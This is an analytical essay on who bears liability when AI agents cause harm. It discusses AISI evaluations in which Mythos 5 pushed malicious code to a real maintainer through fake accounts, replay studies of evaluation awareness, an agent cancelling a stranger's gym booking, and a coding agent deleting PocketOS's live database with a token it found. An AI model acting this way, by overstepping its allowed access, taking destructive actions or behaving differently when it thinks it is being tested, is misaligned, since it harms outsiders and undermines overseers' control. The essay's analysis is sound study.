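AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two in a single run, and the other models took none.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

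If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to go out of scope, there would have been only about a 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of their ten out-of-scope runs. AISI wrote the prompts and ran the harness for both models, so the gap suggests the choice of model mattered a great deal.

However, this was not a controlled experiment. The 2% figure was calculated as if every run were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. One bad run may therefore have led to others, which would make the nine Mythos 5 runs weaker evidence than nine independent ones. AISI also used two networks, and only some runs had the faulty prompt. The published totals don't show whether each model got the same mix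 of networks and prompts.

The other five models showed no misconduct, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model as prone to misconduct as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without any about one time in eight. The five are clearly better as a group, but there were too few runs to show that any one of them is better. A model might also stay in scope because it isn't capable enough to carry out an attack like this.

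GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate is also specific to this test. The same model ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. During that attack, OpenAI's harness ran it alongside far more agents and often gave it a much larger budget.

### Eight models in the same scenarios

AISI later ran a fairer comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues describe 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each had a clearly stated target and began by giving the agent a summary of its failed attempts so far. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so no real person was at risk. The researchers recorded how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasoning of agents that refrained.

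| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
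| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 again does far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, by roughly the same ratio as in the original test, so the earlier gap is unlikely to be an accident of which runs had the faulty prompt. Mythos 5 attacked in most runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in almost none, and because the task and harness were the same, the difference came from the model.

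The lower figures should be read with caution. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with a longer context window. GPT-6 Astra broke no rules in 96 tasks on SWE-bench Pro but came second in this test. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it believes its surroundings are real.

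Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only for that reason, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the newer models' improvement reflects better alignment.

They also examined how agents justified going ahead. Some took a generic message to continue the task as permission to attack. A harness designer may consider "not finished, try again" neutral, but an agent that has just proposed something doubtful can take it as approval.

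### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the main run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced the misleading words in the summary with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainers were not among its authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator supplied the results of the agent's actions over the next 50 turns.

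The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of the 25 reruns. Yet the model seems to have understood them. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, it usually said the attack was harmful and out of scope when the researchers paused the task and asked about it.

Most of the other models the researchers compared, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also continued the attack in situations where they described it as harmful when asked. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

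The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, which told the agent to leave the maintainers alone and undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 reruns, which AISI finds concerning. The other 22 reruns matter just as much for the prompt author's share of responsibility, because a direct order stopped the attack in those runs after sixteen statements about the situation, including one that the maintainers were out of scope, had changed nothing. This supports Anthropic's advice to write limits as instructions instead of descriptions.

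The test may understate the effect of an order, because this one appeared in the agent's working notes, which still listed the attack among the next steps. An order in the system prompt would have been separate from the agent's conflicting plan.

Anthropic's own replays suggest that the attack was easier to prevent than to stop once it was under way. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. When replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

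AISI's replays all started late, which could explain why its clarifications had no effect on the attack rate. But timing may be only part of the explanation, because AISI's edits gave the model facts, whereas Anthropic's early edit presented a worry as the model's own.

AISI also found signs of momentum. As the reruns with all 16 clarifications went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. What the agent had seen during the reruns didn't justify this change. In 18 of the 25 cases, an AI grader judged that this evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in one case that it pointed towards a link.

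A harness designer should therefore run any check before the agent first contacts anyone outside the test.

### Whether a prompt must forbid obvious wrongs

AISI said it left out a rule against deceiving people because such rules hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Whether this is a good excuse depends on what a prompt author can reasonably assume.

AISI's position has considerable merit. Nobody can list every wrong an agent might commit. AISI's task excluded some machines on its own network, but no one would think to add an unrelated programmer to such a list. A person hired to attack a practice network wouldn't need to be told to leave strangers alone. Developers also train their models to respect limits that users leave unstated, and market them as able to do so. They can hardly complain when a customer relies on that ability.

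The missing rule doesn't seem to have persuaded Mythos 5, either. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Fewer than 1% of Mythos 5's answers mentioned the maintainer's absence from the list of exclusions, while 90% cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. These answers may not reveal why the model acted as it did, but they give little sign that it searched the rules for a gap.

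On the other hand, AISI had asked the agent to attack something, and professional security testers do sometimes trick the staff of the organisation that hired them. Instructions that don't mention deception are therefore more ambiguous in a hacking exercise than in a request to download a sales report. AISI had also removed the filters that might otherwise have caught the attack, so more depended on the instructions, and it could easily have added a line about deception.

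Some of the model's arguments also depended on AISI having set the task properly, which it hadn't done in this run. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the route it had found was probably the intended one. In 17%, it argued that no responsible tester would have an agent target a real stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. An explicit prohibition leaves much less room for such reasoning because the agent doesn't have to guess what the tester intended.

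AISI also had some warning. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and AISI's agents began their misconduct on July 25. The cases differed, because the agents in that attack had got out through security flaws, while AISI's had permission to be on the internet. Four days is also a short time to redesign a test, but it is long enough to add a sentence to a prompt or pause a run.

The omission doesn't excuse the model's conduct, which was wrong under any sensible reading of the task. It can still count against AISI, because a prompt author can be careless in failing to prevent something that another party should never have done. With earlier models, it was reasonable to say that nobody knew such a rule was necessary. That excuse was already less convincing by late July, and anyone running a similar test now can't use it.

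The same standard would be too demanding for the office worker, who wanted a report and had no particular reason to think about stolen passwords. AISI, by contrast, employs experts, chose a dangerous task and knew which safeguards it had switched off.

### Where AISI and Anthropic disagree

When the incident became public, AISI admitted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On August 31, Anthropic noted that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which hadn't been the case in Anthropic's own incidents.

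By October 23, when both published their follow-up studies, Anthropic was much more critical of its model. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny, and had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering against real people. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it does not use the model's failings to excuse its own set-up. AISI, the customer, and Anthropic, the supplier, therefore agree that the harness should have contained the agent and that the agent should not have behaved in a way that required it.

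Anthropic considers the model's overreach somewhat less severe than in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and the faulty prompt made success by those methods "very difficult, if not impossible". AISI stresses that the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents with proper instructions also went out of scope. Both can be right, because Anthropic was judging one run and AISI was explaining all ten.

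Sources disagree more about the newer models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of its replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the dispute as whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI is more cautious and regards the cause as unknown. The cause matters for liability as well as safety. If the newer models are better aligned, Anthropic could have prevented much of this behaviour through training, but if they have only learned to recognise tests, customers can't rely on the improvement.

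AISI's main hypothesis is that Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion would let the model finish its task. AISI can't test this because, unlike Anthropic, it has no access to the training process. A customer can show that a model behaves badly under certain conditions, but usually must rely on the developer to explain why.

AISI was equally able to study its own part in the problem, but did little of this in its published replays. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the model and the notes but kept the instruction "Don't give up". They don't report how often Mythos 5 would have attacked if it had been given a correct task description or a way to report failure. Judging by the evidence from ImpossibleBench and Anthropic's research model, either change might have prevented some attacks, especially early in a run. AISI has shown convincingly that Mythos 5 behaved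 worse than other models in the same harness, but not how much better it would have behaved in a well-designed one.

AISI has since added checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, which will conduct an independent review.

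## When a customer writes the prompt: a gym booking and a deleted database

Unlike AISI, most people who give goals to agents are customers using a model and a harness that others designed. In April 2026, two of these customers gave their agents ordinary jobs. Andrew Bird, an Australian who works in AI, wanted a place in a gym class, and his agent allegedly removed a stranger from a waitlist. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had an agent working on its systems, and the agent deleted the company's live database.

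| | Gym booking | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt author | Bird | PocketOS |
| Harness | OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Bird set up himself | Cursor, a commercial coding tool |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Access the agent used | Bird's access to the booking system | A token that PocketOS had created and stored |
| System where the harm happened | The gym's booking software | Railway, a hosting company |
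| Outsiders affected | Another gym member | Rental firms and their customers |

No account of either case mentions an outer loop or an instruction from the customer to keep trying. Each agent went wrong within its inner loop while working on a single request, so a cap on restarts wouldn't have prevented the harm.

### A question about a waitlist

Bird, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, described building a bot to book gym classes because popular ones filled up quickly. The bot found that the booking software didn't properly check what each user was allowed to do. It could book classes months before they were supposed to be available and cancel other members' reservations, though Bird didn't write that it had cancelled any.

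That claim comes from an August 10 ABC News report, summarised by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The agent had already found a way around the booking limit when Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether it could move him up. It replied that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that the cancellation had gone through, moving Bird to third. When Bird asked it to undo this, it said it couldn't add the person back.

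Nobody has published the full wording of Bird's prompts. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the first as a request to book a sold-out class, while Bird's post mentions only popular classes. The evidence for the cancellation is the agent's own messages, and the gym doesn't appear to have confirmed it. Information Age also notes that people were sceptical because Bird's employer sells AI products to other businesses. Bird later took the post down and declined an interview with the BBC.

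A later experiment makes the story more plausible. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), the security company Aikido built an imitation booking system with the same two weaknesses and ran Opus 4.6 on it through an April version of OpenClaw. The agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs, five of them after the first message. It cancelled another user's reservation in two runs, although the researchers never explicitly told it to exploit a flaw.

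Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate. With two cancellations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido also ran the model without extended reasoning, and the researchers thought it would probably have refused more often with reasoning on. The experiment shows that this model and harness could do what Bird described, but not that they did so at his gym.

### What Bird could have foreseen

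Bird's first request was as innocent as the office worker's. The second is harder to defend, because the agent had already got past one of the gym's rules, and moving one person up a waitlist means moving someone else down or off it. A careful user would have told the agent to report what it found before changing anything.

Even so, Bird asked only whether a move was possible, and the agent answered by trying it on a real person. It called this a test, but it couldn't reverse the result. A person with the same access would normally have understood that checking whether they could cancel a stranger's booking is different from cancelling it.

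Bird's job matters too. Men's Fitness identifies him as head of AI at the technology company Affinda. Krebs on Security (2026), a widely read security blog, warned on March 8 that assistants like OpenClaw were blurring the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the gym case to April 30. By then, a head of AI could reasonably be expected to know about such warnings, but an ordinary gym member might well not.

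The clearest official advice is in a notice on the case from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, published on August 11, too late to help Bird. ASD (2026) advises individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, especially those that might affect third-party services or other users. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so the advice to approve the agent's actions is more useful here.

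Bird acknowledged that the generous permissions that made the agent useful also "gave it room to overachieve", and he still thought they were worth granting. But he gets the benefit of that trade-off, while other gym members bear part of the risk.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions don't explicitly outline. That describes the danger but doesn't settle who is to blame, because people use agents to avoid spelling out every action, and most of the unlisted steps are harmless. A fairer test is whether the customer would have recognised the step as wrong if the agent had proposed it first. Bird's attempt to undo the cancellation suggests that he would have.

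### Who could have protected the other gym member

The company behind the booking software probably had the easiest remedy. Its servers needed to check that a cancellation request came from the person who held the reservation, which would have stopped a human as well as an agent. TechRepublic notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked this kind of missing check first in its 2023 list of risks for interfaces between programs.

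Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI hadn't created the flaw but had found it faster than a human would. This is a good reason to hold the software company partly responsible, but it doesn't excuse the cancellation, because a missing check doesn't give anyone permission to cancel a stranger's booking.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the case "pretty fun" and said that any harness could have done the same, but that the latest models from leading companies would usually reject such behavior. He is probably right about harnesses, but this is a weak defense for a harness designer, because it gives every designer a reason to require approval before an agent changes something that belongs to another person. In his second point, he shifts responsibility to the model developer, although users can still connect OpenClaw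 to an older model.

According to TechRepublic, Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.6 system card in February, before the incident, that the model could be "overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, and could take risky actions without asking.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS case is much better documented, because the founder and the hosting company both published detailed accounts that agree on the central facts. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an agent doing a routine task on Friday, April 24, in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When a login didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

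The agent needed a token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Deleting the volume erased the live database and the stored backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

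On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms no longer had any record of their reservations. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered everything, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane had feared. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate emergency backups off-site and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But the rental firms had already lost a working Saturday, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

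### Which safeguard each company says was missing

Crane blamed Railway most. He wanted it to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, offer tokens limited to particular operations, and store backups separately from the data they protect. He complained that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems, yet the agent's request went through. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

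Railway conceded part of this. It had delayed deletion by 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but not when a program sent the same request directly. Within days, Railway extended the delay to direct requests. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company's post appeared "to admit some culpability", and reported that the two companies are now working together on improvements.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's had the widest possible access, but admitted that Railway's set-up process hadn't made the choice obvious. Both accounts may be accurate, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit an agent to one workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted one that could change web addresses but not delete data. A token limited to the staging environment would have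 protected the live database, but one limited to the live environment might not have.

Railway's 48-hour delay was probably the cheapest effective safeguard. The company had already built it for its website, one change protected every customer, and the delay would have worked regardless of why the agent deleted the database. Railway made the change quickly, which suggests it wasn't very expensive, although American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

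Railway also had some warning. In a thread on its support forum, *Postgress volume lost*, another customer reported losing a database through the same kind of direct request on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the documentation made this clear. The reply may have come after the PocketOS incident, but the documentation it quotes shows that Railway had designed the feature this way. Yet Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first reacted by telling Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

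PocketOS could also have taken cheap precautions. It could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company, which would also have protected it against hardware failure and human error. It could have kept the token out of files that the agent could read. Crane says that PocketOS would never have stored the token there if it had known how powerful it was. That is a reasonable defense of where it kept the token, but it doesn't excuse relying on a three-month-old copy of data that its customers couldn't operate without.

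Cursor and Anthropic controlled the agent more directly. Cursor could have required human approval for any request to a live system that used a password or token the user hadn't supplied for the task. Anthropic's February system card had described Opus 4.6 finding and using another person's GitHub token, so both companies had reason to expect that this model might use a token it came across. But approval prompts keep interrupting useful work, whereas users would barely notice a 48-hour delay until someone needed to reverse a mistake.

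### Warnings, defaults and expectations

A warning can shift responsibility to a customer only if the customer was likely to see it and could act on it. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane calls this warning "buried", and customers expect a product labelled as a backup to survive the loss of the original. Railway's website also delayed deletions and offered an undo button, so a customer who had seen the button would reasonably expect the same protection elsewhere.

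Another weakness of Anthropic's warning about "overly agentic" behavior is that it appeared in a long technical document that most customers of Cursor or OpenClaw have little reason to read. People who build harnesses are much more likely to read it, so the warning counts more against Cursor than against PocketOS. It also counts against Anthropic to some extent, because a company that has described a fault can't later claim to be surprised by it.

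However, if Cursor advertised that its guardrails could stop destructive commands, PocketOS had some reason to rely on them, and Crane stresses that PocketOS had paid for the most capable model and written explicit safety rules. Crane also lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents had reportedly ignored instructions. In December 2025, one user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug. This history is evidence against Cursor, as Crane argues, but the more public the failures were, the harder it is for a professional customer to say that another one was unforeseeable.

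Abdelwahab argues that agents have undermined the assumptions behind older software. A human who sends a deletion request usually knows why, while an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift. Railway had been encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform, and according to Crane it promoted a tool for this the day before the incident. A company that does this should expect agents to make this sort of mistake. Railway says that its own built-in agent holds every destructive step for the user's review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a complaint on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo describes that agent deleting a database after being asked to look into a connection error. Nobody appears to have verified the complaint, but it is a reason for some doubt about Railway's assurance.

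### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treated this answer as testimony "on the record" and made it the headline of his post.

The value of the agent's confession varies from one statement to the next. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which anyone with the log can check. It quoted a safety rule, and Crane confirms that the wording matches Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. Railway's records independently confirm the request and the token. These parts are reliable because other evidence supports them, but the confession adds little to that evidence.

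The agent's explanation of its action is much weaker evidence. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible continuation of the conversation. By then the conversation includes the action, its result and a question implying that something went wrong, so an apology is likely whether or not it describes what caused the action. Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' own statements when it first explained its incidents. Rerunning the PocketOS transcript with one detail changed, such as a label marking the volume as live, would provide much better evidence of the cause than the confession does.

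The confession may even be too harsh. The rule the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent extended the rule by analogy, reasoning that deleting a database is far worse than overwriting code. A sensible employee would do the same, but a lawyer for PocketOS who relied on the confession would still have to address the rule's wording.

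A court would probably treat the agent's message about the deleted database as the output of a product, useful mainly for finding records that can confirm it. The message isn't a confession in the legal sense, because an admission usually counts against the party that makes it, and the agent isn't a party to any dispute. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had authorised the agent to accept blame for them. The message from Bird's agent about the waitlist is somewhat better evidence, because the agent was reporting an action it had just taken, but the booking company's logs would still need to support it.

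### How contracts move the loss

A contract can determine who pays, whoever is to blame. Software contracts usually move losses towards the customer in three ways. Under a disclaimer, the supplier provides the product "as is", with no promise that it will work safely. A cap limits how much the supplier must pay if it is at fault. An indemnity requires one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

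A liability cap can leave a customer with little compensation even when the supplier is clearly at fault. Suppose a company pays $40 a month for each of ten programmers to use a coding agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees. If the agent causes a loss of $250,000, the company can recover at most $4,800, or about 2%. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, which may be most of the loss when a business can't operate for a day.

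In the standard business terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both used a cap of this kind, limiting their liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both also promised to defend business customers against certain claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property, but that promise would not help a customer whose agent broke into a booking system or deleted a database. Business customers in turn had to cover some claims by third parties arising from how they used the service. OpenAI capped its liability to consumers at the greater of $100 or a year's payments. Companies revise such terms often, and consumer law can override some of them.

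OpenClaw offers its users even less. It is free software under the MIT licence, a short standard text that disclaims all warranties and liability. This is normal for volunteer projects, and it would be hard to publish free software if authors had to pay for every misuse. But it means that someone in Bird's position who connects OpenClaw to a commercial model has a contract with one large company that caps its liability, and a licence from a programmer who accepts no liability.

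These terms fit badly with the control each party has. Customers can't retrain the model and often can't see which rules the harness adds to their prompts. But they can choose what access to give, keep their own backups and decide whether an agent is worth using, so it's reasonable for them to bear some of the loss. A cap of a year's fees makes them bear much more than that, and it leaves the supplier with little financial reason to prevent large losses, apart from its reputation and the risk of claims from outsiders. Insurance could cover the rest, but only if the customer's policy doesn't exclude losses caused by AI.

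### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract binds only the people who make it. The gym member who lost a place on the waitlist hadn't accepted Anthropic's terms or OpenClaw's licence, so neither can limit the member's claim. Any contract the member had with the gym could limit a claim against the gym, but it wouldn't protect Bird or Anthropic unless it was written to cover them.

The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, whose terms may have limited what they could recover from it. They didn't need contracts with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic to use PocketOS's software. Without one, a firm seeking compensation from any of those companies would probably have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, which is often difficult when the loss is purely financial. The drivers who turned up to collect cars were one step further removed, since they were customers of the rental firms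 rather than of PocketOS.

An indemnity doesn't stop an outsider from suing. If a court ordered a model developer to pay $50,000 to someone whose account an agent had broken into, the developer might then recover the money from the customer who wrote the prompt, if the indemnity covered that kind of claim. The outsider would be paid either way. But if the customer had no money, the developer would bear the loss, so the indemnity is worth least when the customer is an individual like Bird.

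Suppliers therefore can't remove the risk through contracts with their customers. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

For small harms, the larger obstacle is finding out what happened. The rental firms knew within a day that their records were gone, and Crane told them why. The person at the top of the waitlist would have seen that their place was cancelled, but not that someone else's agent had cancelled it. Bird had the agent write to the software company about the flaw, but no published account mentions anyone telling the person who lost the place.

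## How negligence and criminal law would treat a harmful loop

Someone harmed by a stranger's agent usually has no contract with the people who built or started it, so their most likely claim is for negligence, the general law of carelessly caused harm. In an American court, according to Abungu (2026), *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the claimant was injured, and that the breach caused the injury and was closely enough connected to it for the law to hold the defendant liable. English courts apply a similar test.

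To test these steps, suppose the supplier in the password case sells frozen food and spends $30,000 finding out who got into its systems. Suppose also that the colleague's account could adjust the temperature of one of the supplier's cold stores. While looking for the report, the agent changed the setting, and $200,000 of stock spoiled. The supplier sues the office worker, the harness designer and the model developer.

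### Which losses count

The supplier will struggle to recover the $30,000, a typical cost of a break-in, because courts generally recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example very close to the password case. A model repeatedly gets into someone's online database and damages nothing, but the owner has to pay for an investigation. Under current tort law, the owner has no claim. The spoiled stock is different because ordinary negligence law protects property.

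Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support. New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, although the loss was purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known that this employee was at special risk of committing fraud. A developer whose own safety report describes a model using another person's login is in a similar position. But this duty is still only a proposal, and today the supplier would probably have to absorb the $30,000.

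Even for physical damage, American courts disagree about how to decide whether a duty exists. Abungu reports that most consider whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding this, but Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do. If a judge considers whether the particular injury was foreseeable, a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent spoiling frozen food while looking for a sales report. Abungu wants judges to use broad categories instead, and to accept in general that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Abungu argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose performance over predictability, so developers shouldn't escape liability on those grounds. That is fair if a more predictable system could have done the job, but less so if none existed. The proposal covers only personal injury, so the supplier could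 use it only by analogy.

### What a cap and an exit are worth

Deciding whether someone was careless usually starts from an accident in New York harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew removed a line between two rows of moored barges, and one row broke loose. The barge *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours.

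In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away. He added that the barge must not be "the bargee's prison" and left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

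An attendant on a barge has much in common with a person watching a loop, but a harness designer has cheaper precautions available. To apply the formula to a cap or an exit, compare its cost with the expected harm it would avoid. The following figures are invented:

- The harness can make 1,000 attempts in a night.
- One job in a hundred is impossible by the permitted route. On those jobs, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending in an exploit.
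- On all other jobs, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. There are no exploits, roughly in line with the finding by Chen and colleagues that unsafe requests came after agents were stuck.
- An exploit costs outsiders $2,000 on average, because most do little damage and a few spoil a cold store.
- Stopping a solvable job too early costs $20 of someone's time.

Without a cap or an exit, 63% of impossible jobs end in an exploit, so the expected harm per job is 1% × 63% × $2,000, or about $12.60. A cap of 100 attempts reduces that share to 9.5% and the expected harm to $1.90. It also cuts off 0.6% of the solvable jobs, which costs about 10 cents per job.

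If agents have an exit that they take on 10% of attempts when they are stuck, the expected harm falls to about 20 cents. The exit also ends some solvable jobs early, because agents sometimes take it when they are making progress. If they take it on 0.1% of those attempts, 2% of solvable jobs end early. If a clumsier design raises that rate to 1%, 17% end early.

| Precaution | Harm avoided per job | Cost per job | Careless to leave it out? |
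|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 attempts | $10.70 | $0.10 | Yes |
| Careful exit, with the cap already in place | $1.70 | $0.40 | Yes |
| Clumsy exit, with the cap already in place | $1.70 | $3.30 | No |
| Clumsy exit, with no cap | $12.40 | $3.30 | Yes |

On these figures, the office worker's harness designer was careless, because either precaution would have been worth its cost. The cap would still be worth having if the average exploit cost outsiders only $25. But a designer who already had a cap would have no duty to add an exit that made agents abandon one solvable job in six.

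The parties would argue mostly about P, which courts judge by what the defendant knew or should have known beforehand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, given the published incidents, anyone deploying an agent ought to know that agents can take unauthorised and irreversible actions. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for a professional after the summer of 2026. A private warning, such as the alert OpenAI's staff received on June 27, raises P much further because it concerns agents that are still running, and pausing a test is usually a small burden by comparison.

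*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this way of defining negligence, and raises the question of whether minor harms would matter if an agent had helped to cure cancer. Hand's formula makes that question easier than it sounds, because B is the burden of the missing precaution, and a cap on attempts would rarely prevent the cure.

The harness designer's best defense may be that it followed industry custom, since neither Claude Code nor Codex sets a default cap on how long an agent may pursue a goal. Judge Learned Hand thought custom might settle whether a barge needed an attendant at night. But in an earlier case about tugs without radios, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he wrote that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

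The law measures the office worker against a reasonable person in the same position. Most people asking for a sales report wouldn't think of stolen passwords, though an expert running a hacking test would. The formula alone would be harsher on the worker, because adding "use only my account" takes almost no effort, so even a tiny risk would justify it.

For the model developer, the precaution is better training, and the burden includes making the model less useful. Anthropic's decision to leave out tasks that taught Mythos 5 to accept failure would be a good test case. The tasks already existed, so the main burden of using them was that, as Anthropic suspected at the time, they made the model lazy. A court would have to judge the decision by that suspicion and the weak evidence for it, even though Anthropic has since abandoned the suspicion.

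The supplier also has to prove all this without having seen the harness. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, warns that agents leave sparse records and don't behave the same way twice. Ramakrishnan would let claimants take a case to a jury if they show that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further proof of negligence. Courts already allow something similar for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been negligent.

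### Proving what would have happened otherwise

Robertson (2009) explains that a claimant must show that, more likely than not, the defendant's wrongful conduct was necessary for the injury. Wrongful conduct here means only the careless part of what the defendant did. There would have been no login without the harness, but the supplier has to show that a harness with a cap or an exit would probably have prevented it.

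Hand applied this reasoning to the barge *Anna C*. He concluded that the attendant's absence didn't cause the barge to break loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest. But the absence did help cause the sinking, because an attendant would have found the leak and called for help.

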